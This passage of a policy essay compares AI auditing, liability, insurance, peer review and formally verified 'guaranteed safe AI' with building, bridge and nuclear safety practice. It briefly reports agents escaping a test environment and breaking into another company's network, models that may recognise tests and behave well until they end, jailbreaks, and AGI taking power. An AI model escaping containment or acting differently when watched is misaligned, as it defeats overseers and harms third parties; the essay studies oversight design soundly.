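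The alliance also worried that SB 813 might make companies feel obliged to buy audits as protection in court. Under the bill, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. But this pressure could also start a custom. If most developers bought similar audits, a court could compare a careless developer's conduct with theirs.

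Two other arrangements depend on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and in early October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

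The other promise concerns embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them on 12 September and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is there every day could notice a worrying alert much sooner than an auditor who comes once a year, but may also come to share the staff's assumptions after working alongside them for months.

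The table compares these arrangements with the German check on a building's design.

| | Who pays the checker | What the checker may see | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer, whatever the result | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, in force by 2029 | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No |
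| White House accord, signed September 2026 | No binding rule | No binding rule | No legal power |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged September 2026 | No binding rule | No binding rule | No legal power |
| German checking engineer | The owner, usually at a fixed rate | Calculations, drawings and the building site | Yes, builders must wait for the check |

None of the AI arrangements gives a checker the power to stop a release. In Illinois, an auditor who finds a serious breach can only report it, possibly months after the model came out. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is not like getting a permit. A developer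 that never filed one would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Giving auditors a veto now would be risky because an AI auditor would often have to base it on a personal judgement about an uncertain test, whereas a checking engineer can compare a beam with a building code. A more modest step would be to require an audit before each major release and let a regulator decide what to do with the result. Even this would need far more auditors than exist today, and Brundage and colleagues list the shortage among the most urgent problems.

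### What insurers can price

Liability can influence a company without inspections. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to prevent it, including in ways no regulator has thought of. Liability works best for harms that are frequent, easy to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files.

Insurers can price such harms too. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of suffering $100,000 of damage from an AI agent. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely have to pay more than $12 million. It can charge each firm a little over $1,000 a year and offer a discount to those that restrict what their agents can do.

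Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that one flaw will hit them all in the same year. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the remaining one. It would need to keep far more money in reserve, and it would have no run of small claims to help it learn whether the risk was really 1%. Insurers have already asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want officials to settle these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks from frontier developers that sell to the government.

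Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent damage greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, but save the developer only $50 million. Society would be better off with the safeguard, but a developer that looked only at its own finances wouldn't buy it.

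Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, because the insurer would charge for damage the developer couldn't pay for. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and none could cover $1 trillion. Money also can't compensate people who have died. ASME's defence of the industrial exemption fails for frontier AI because no developer can be properly insured against the worst outcomes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has proposed that courts use smaller cases to charge developers for uninsurable risks. If an accident could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that danger. For example, if an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, the extra award would be $100 million. The developer would then pay for the risk before causing a disaster it couldn't afford. The proposal's weakness is that juries have no accident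 record from which to estimate the probability, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold.

### Copying the nuclear operators

American law instead requires each nuclear reactor operator to buy a large amount of private insurance against accidents. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute up to a limit, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

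Nuclear plant operators also inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company to examine another's plants. In a September 2026 article for the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposes that AI companies copy it. He discloses that he sits on the institute's independent advisory board but is not an employee.

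Victor separates two jobs that people often combine under the word "regulation". One is to learn about new risks and spread the knowledge, which he thinks the institute does well. The other is to set binding rules and punish those who break them. He believes some companies and the Trump administration are resisting the first because they fear the second. He would start with a few large companies working in the United States and add others later. He considers embedded evaluators similar but says they lack the necessary independence.

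The people best able to judge a frontier model mostly work for its maker or a competitor, a problem that peer review would address. But nuclear operators in 1979 could share their methods with little commercial risk, because most of them had a regional monopoly. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets during an inspection. Victor accepts that companies won't want to lend their key staff or expose their intellectual property. He would recruit permanent reviewers from among engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay.

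Victor credits the institute with making nuclear power safer and more profitable but gives no figures. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer review needs a regulator's backing. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then pressed the owner's board to replace its management, and the top executives left. Victor agrees that self-regulation depends on companies fearing that the government will otherwise step in. In his view, the American government seems to have lost the ability to make AI companies believe that threat, whoever is president.

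## Is AI too different from a bridge for the comparison to hold?

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He shared the fear that AI could end humanity, but he thought most people who held it had rejected those practices wholesale, which he called "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the most important job was to write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages defining, for each area of use, what an AI system should do and how much error was acceptable.

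Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), posted on 2 February, is a reply to Achiam. Byrnes researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do practically any mental work that people do. He used to be a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert on that kind of engineering, only to have seen it up close. (Achiam has since left OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up the team he led and made him "chief futurist", and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among the people who had gone by mid-August.)

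### How far Achiam and Byrnes agree

Both men think that other professions know how to make dangerous things work, and both want AI developers to meet that standard. Byrnes denies that developers can meet it yet. According to him, a team building something that must not fail needs several kinds of knowledge:

- It knows what the thing should do in every situation that matters. A bridge, for example, should stay up and sway less than a set amount under a given traffic load and wind.
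- It knows the conditions the thing will meet, including any people who may try to break it.
- It has a model that starts from the tolerances of the components and predicts how the whole will perform.
- It runs tests that produce measurements, not just a pass or a fail, so that a mismatch with the model reveals something the team left out.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI that builds a company like Amazon, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a full specification in 1994, because the business of renting out computing power, which later became a large part of Amazon, didn't exist until he and his staff invented it. An AGI founder would likewise be valuable because it would decide for itself what to do, in conditions nobody had described, and faster than people could check.

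Byrnes thinks the old practices are still relevant. His colleagues could test their sensor for heat and radiation, but they couldn't test it inside the sun's atmosphere, so it had to work the first time. He expects the same to be true when AGIs first spread around the world and have a chance to take power permanently. He thinks careful engineering is the minimum needed to make the task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless". He blames OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks lack the ability and culture to work that way and mostly don't even want to.

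His conditions apply to design by calculation, but engineers also have practices that need much less knowledge. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer from refining and chemicals says his discipline includes statistics, probabilistic risk assessment, maintenance planning, and investigating incidents and near misses. A company can investigate a near miss without a complete specification of what its system should do, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Byrnes's argument therefore counts against Achiam's claim that the practices would be enough, but not against adopting the ones that already work.

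The two men also have different systems in mind. One reader of Byrnes's post noted that AI companies already write long documents about how a chatbot should behave when asked about topics like bioweapons or medical advice, and that these documents grow as the models improve. So chatbot developers are already doing roughly what Achiam proposed, but they still have no model that predicts from a chatbot's weights whether it will follow the document.

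### Specifying what must never happen

One answer to Byrnes's first condition is that developers only need to specify what an AI system must not do. Nancy Leveson, who co-led the ACM task force on licensing, developed a method of hazard analysis that works this way. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent. Then they look for hazardous states, meaning system states that could lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. A reader of Byrnes's post gives the example of a device that lightning would destroy. Engineers can't control lightning, so they treat "outdoors during a thunderstorm" as the forbidden state and design the system to stay out of it.

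Next they identify who or what can keep the system out of that state and ask how each command could go wrong. Suppose a developer is testing how well agents can hack, and the forbidden state is "an agent has a route to the internet". One important command is "stop the test".

| How the command can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff see an alert and let the test continue |
| Somebody gives it needlessly | False alarms halt so much work that staff start to ignore them |
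| It comes too late | The agents are already inside another company's network |
| It ends too soon | Staff restart the test before closing every route out |

OpenAI made the first and last of these mistakes in June and July 2026. A team could have written this table beforehand without knowing anything about how the agents reasoned.

Byrnes answers that a list of prohibitions is useful only if the developer can make an AGI obey it. If the AGI follows the letter of the rules, it will find loopholes, however long the list. If it follows their spirit, the developer could replace 300 pages with the single rule "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

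This is a good argument against rules that the AI itself has to follow. But the rule in the example is for engineers, who can remove the network cable whether or not the agent agrees. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two computer scientists who have worked on safety-critical systems for decades, call such outside controls "guards". They point out that operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by watching a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without following every event in the core.

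Guards protect less as an AI system gets more freedom. An AGI running a company needs internet access, a bank account and contact with customers. Its forbidden states would include deceiving a supplier, which no instrument measures.

Writing the requirements is also harder than Achiam's "just sit down and write" suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in validating the safety requirements, rather than in checking that the finished system met them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the flight-control software. Aircraft makers have much more experience of writing such requirements than AI developers do.

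### How masons managed without mechanics

Byrnes's third condition is a model that predicts performance. Masons built the great Gothic cathedrals without one, centuries before anyone could calculate stresses, so perhaps AI developers can also manage with trial and error and rules of thumb.

The Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman explained in the 1960s why the masons succeeded. Stone is weak when pulled but very strong when squeezed, and the stresses in a cathedral are low. Heyman calculated that a column of ordinary sandstone could rise about 2 kilometres before its own weight crushed its base. So a stone building is much more likely to fall because its parts tip and hinge than because the stone is crushed. It will stand if its weight can reach the ground along some path that stays inside the masonry.

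Whether such a path exists depends on shape, not size. A semicircular arch that carries only its own weight needs to be about 11% as thick as its radius. An arch with a radius of 5 metres must be about 54 centimetres thick, and one with a radius of 10 metres about 1.07 metres. A mason could therefore test a design with small blocks, or copy the proportions of a church that had stood for a century and make everything twice as big. Doubling the dimensions also doubles the stress, which is why Galileo's scaled-up ships and obelisks broke. But in a cathedral, twice a very low stress was still low. (The masons had failures too. Part of the vault at Beauvais, the tallest of the Gothic cathedrals, fell in 1284.)

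Iron bridges were different, because buckling and wind can make proportions that are safe in a small bridge unsafe in a large one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites figures that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers had better theory. Steel, codes and inspections also improved in the meantime, so theory doesn't account for all of the sixtyfold drop. But the early figure shows how badly building without theory can go when a structure's safety depends on its size.

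AI developers do have one rule that works across sizes. As they add data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls in a regular way. Nobody has found a similar rule for whether a model will deceive its users or break out of a test. Larger models have also gained abilities that nobody predicted, so they seem more like iron bridges than stone arches. People can sometimes build safely without a theory, as the cathedral masons did, but the masons managed it only because they were lucky in their material.

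### Can researchers supply the missing model?

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing will ever be enough for the most dangerous systems. They recall that OpenAI and others spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would prove that a system is safe, much as an engineer calculates that a beam will hold. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

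An invented example shows how this could work even when nobody understands the AI. Suppose an AI system controls the water inlet of a tank that must never fill above 3 metres. In the world model, the open inlet raises the level by at most 10 centimetres a minute, and a sensor that reads the level every minute is accurate to within 5 centimetres. A simple guard closes the inlet whenever the reading is above 2.80 metres. The inlet can then be open only if the true level is 2.85 metres or less, which proves that the water can't be higher than 2.95 metres a minute later, whatever command the AI gives.

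But if the tank has no roof and a storm adds 20 centimetres of rain, the water can overflow. The proof is still correct, but the world model left out the rain. Holtman's safety layer for a car factory had the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model must cover every effect relevant to safety, and suggest exaggerating the dangers where the exact effects are uncertain. That is possible for a tank, but an AI system that advises a government would require a mathematical model of how people react to advice and a formal definition of harm.

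Bloomfield and Rushby regard the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they find elsewhere, but they say it includes only three of the eight steps of ordinary safety engineering. The missing steps include hazard analysis, in which someone might have identified the rain as a hazard, and checking that the requirements address every hazard.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which has already changed direction. Its director said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that the programme had cancelled its selection of researchers for its second area of work. It would widen the first, which had focused on systems that control physical equipment, into a general set of tools for mathematical assurance. Since May 2026, the programme has focused on those tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

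Software suits this approach because engineers can often specify exactly what a program may do. ARIA (2026) cites a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which attackers who started with access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's software couldn't reach the flight controls, because engineers had proved that the parts were separate. A proof of this kind could make the software that confines an AI agent much more secure. It would not show what the agent's goals are, or whether the agent will behave well once people stop confining it.

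### Wind doesn't look for the loose panel

Wind strikes a structure at random, but an attacker chooses where to push. Suppose one panel in a 1,000-panel fence is loose. A falling branch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. A burglar who tries one panel a minute will find it within 17 hours, and one who has read the repair records will go straight to it. The fence's average strength matters most against the branch, but only its weakest panel matters against the burglar.

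Civil engineers also design against deliberate attacks. For nuclear plants, regulators describe a "design basis threat", the most capable attack that the operator must be able to withstand. Safes have a rough counterpart to a factor of safety. American testers try to break into a safe using ordinary tools and the maker's drawings, then rate it by how long it resists, such as 15 or 30 minutes. A bank that buys a 30-minute safe and has a guard check it every 20 minutes has a 10-minute margin.

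AI developers could rate a test environment the same way. If skilled testers, helped by the best available models, needed at least 40 hours to break out, and staff reliably responded to an alarm within 30 minutes, the margin would be large, provided the alarm went off early in the attempt. OpenAI's agents first got out of their test environment weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

The comparison with safes has limits, because the attacker may be the system the developer is testing. Unlike a safe, which doesn't help the burglar, a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Building a stronger bridge also doesn't make the wind stronger, but a developer that trains a more capable model has a more capable possible attacker to contain, so the rating given to last year's model no longer applies.

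The best defences don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough of the necessary material is much more convincing than calculating that such an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an agent on a computer with no network connection can't attack a distant server, however capable it is, unless it persuades a person to help. Few commercial uses of AI allow such strict isolation, so this kind of argument applies mostly to testing and training.

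### The first time that counts

When the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, engineers studied the wreck and built a better bridge. Civil engineers have learned a lot this way because even a terrible collapse leaves the profession and the rest of the world intact. Byrnes fears an AI failure that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

Byrnes thinks the danger comes from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. A reader suggested that developers should aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain hacks. Byrnes compared this to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. It might work 99.99% of the time there and almost never at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable in familiar situations, but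 points out that people can still jailbreak all of them after years of work on the problem.

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, which gives them a great advantage in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that extreme risks call for failure rates as low as 1 in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident of such a rate, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single system some 340,000 years. A million copies could finish in about four months. But testers would learn almost nothing about situations they couldn't safely create, such as one in which the model really could take control of something important.

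One objection is that AI improves gradually, so each model will be only a little more dangerous than the last and its failures will be small enough to learn from. Byrnes replies that if you fear a nuclear bomb of a certain size might set fire to the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth of that size and then one a fifth.

Smaller tests sometimes give useful warning, though his comparison assumes they don't. In the Manhattan Project, physicists addressed the same fear by calculating that such a fire would lose heat too fast to spread, and they could use measurements from small experiments in that calculation. With a good enough theory, people can use the results of a safe test to predict what will happen in a dangerous case. Engineers do this when they test model bridge decks in wind tunnels, because they know how the forces on a small deck relate to those on a large one. AI developers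 have no such theory, so they have to hope that failures at each stage resemble those at the next.

The break-ins of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards, so developers can still learn from accidents at this level of capability. But staff acted on weeks of warnings only after a serious accident, and gradual progress is safe only if people use the time it gives them.

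### Are a million copies like a million cables?

AI developers can copy a model as often as they like, so they could have copies check one another, much as a bridge has spare cables in case one fails. One reader of Byrnes's post hoped that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behaved well, the problem would become how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, which engineers know something about.

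As with two filters on the same model, adding copies greatly reduces errors if the copies fail independently. Suppose three copies vote on whether a request is dangerous, and each is wrong 1 time in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in a million. But if a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all three share, the majority will be wrong about 100 times in a million, more than thirty times as often.

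Copies of one model probably share far more than a tenth of their flaws, because they have identical weights. Given the same input, they make nearly the same calculation, and their answers differ mainly because developers set the model to sample its words partly at random. Having the copies vote can remove mistakes caused by that randomness, but it can't remove a falsehood or bad habit that the model learned in training, or stop a jailbreak that works on every copy. Four bridge cables cut from one bad batch of steel also share flaws, but less completely, because the steel varies a little along its length.

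Copies can also influence one another by communicating, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. A bridge's cables can affect one another only physically, such as when wreckage from a snapped cable damages its neighbours.

Using different designs helps, though less than one might expect. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn against assuming that systems built by separate teams fail independently. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they too probably share many errors. A more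 independent check would combine a model with something different in kind, such as a simple fixed program or a person who has time to look.

### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) raise a stranger objection to copying the engineers. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, and she would die instead of breaking an ankle.

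They apply this to AI in four premises. First, a serious failure will happen, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse things will be. Third, safety measures delay that failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe, and they invite readers to find the false premise.

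An optimist might reply that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, and that even if safety and danger stayed level on average, danger would exceed safety at some point by chance. They think plans to limit the damage from a failure, or to learn from it, face much the same obstacles.

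An example with invented numbers shows where the argument is weakest. Suppose AI's power is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, and a failure does damage equal to the square of that power. The chance of a failure each year is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them.

| | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure each year | 50% | 10% |
| Expected damage from the first failure | 6 | 190 |
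| Expected damage from all failures in ten years, if development continues regardless | 193 | 39 |

The numbers in the middle row support the philosophers' argument. But the last row supports the opposite conclusion, because safety measures also prevent most of the later failures. An early, smaller first disaster is better if it would make people stop for good, but if they would carry on as before, they are better off with the safety measures.

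Even in the first case, people can stop without a disaster. A framework that halts development at a set level of danger limits how powerful AI systems become, as well as making them safer. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that humanity will choose not to build the most powerful systems, but leave it for others to explore. Their argument is most persuasive against a safety measure that a company uses mainly to justify building a more powerful system.

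Bridge builders have felt that temptation too. According to Sibly and Walker, success encouraged designers to build longer and lighter bridges until one fell. But nobody thinks engineers should have made the early bridges weaker. The harm from one bridge collapse is also limited by how many people can stand on the bridge, while Cappelen and colleagues see no clear limit to the damage a powerful AI system could do.

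### Is it ahistorical to make an exception of AI?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that people who emphasise these differences are repeating an old mistake. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), she points out that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each needed its own science, but all arrived at the same principles. Engineers build in redundancy, monitor continuously to notice problems and recover, and combine technical standards with rules that change as evidence comes in. She calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier rather than the newest of these fields. It also wastes time, because each field that starts from nothing has to relearn hard lessons.

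She supports this with a review of published research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases for peer-reviewed papers on AI safety up to November 2023 and added others by following citations from influential work. They narrowed about 2,800 results to 383 papers. Roughly two-thirds of these propose or test a practical remedy, and very few are explicitly about human extinction. The most common subject is coping with noisy or unusual data, which resembles a reliability engineer's ordinary work.

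The review shows that much AI safety research continues older engineering, but it can't show that this research is enough for the systems Byrnes has in mind. Its method also favoured familiar work. The search terms included "robust", a common word in ordinary machine learning, and the review left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where researchers discuss many of the more speculative dangers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge those omissions. The search also ended before developers had agents capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

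Some critics say that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any person. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict standards through decades of learning from failures. She concedes that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges" but expects the same process to work. Her argument is convincing for hiring software, medical tools and most chatbots, whose failures people can see, survive and correct. It doesn't answer Byrnes, who doubts that developers will have decades or that they will be able to learn from every failure.

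Bloomfield and Rushby agree with parts of both sides. Like Kasirzadeh, they want AI developers to learn from older industries, and they think developers concentrate too much on extreme misuse and too little on everyday harms, such as mediocre systems doing important jobs badly. They warn that people who assure AI systems could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to explain their claims to the public. But their experience with critical systems makes them doubt that developers can get from ordinary reliability to extreme reliability in small steps. A team that wants a failure rate thousands of times lower needs different design methods and a much stronger justification, not just more testing. Engineers normally base that justification on knowing how the system works.
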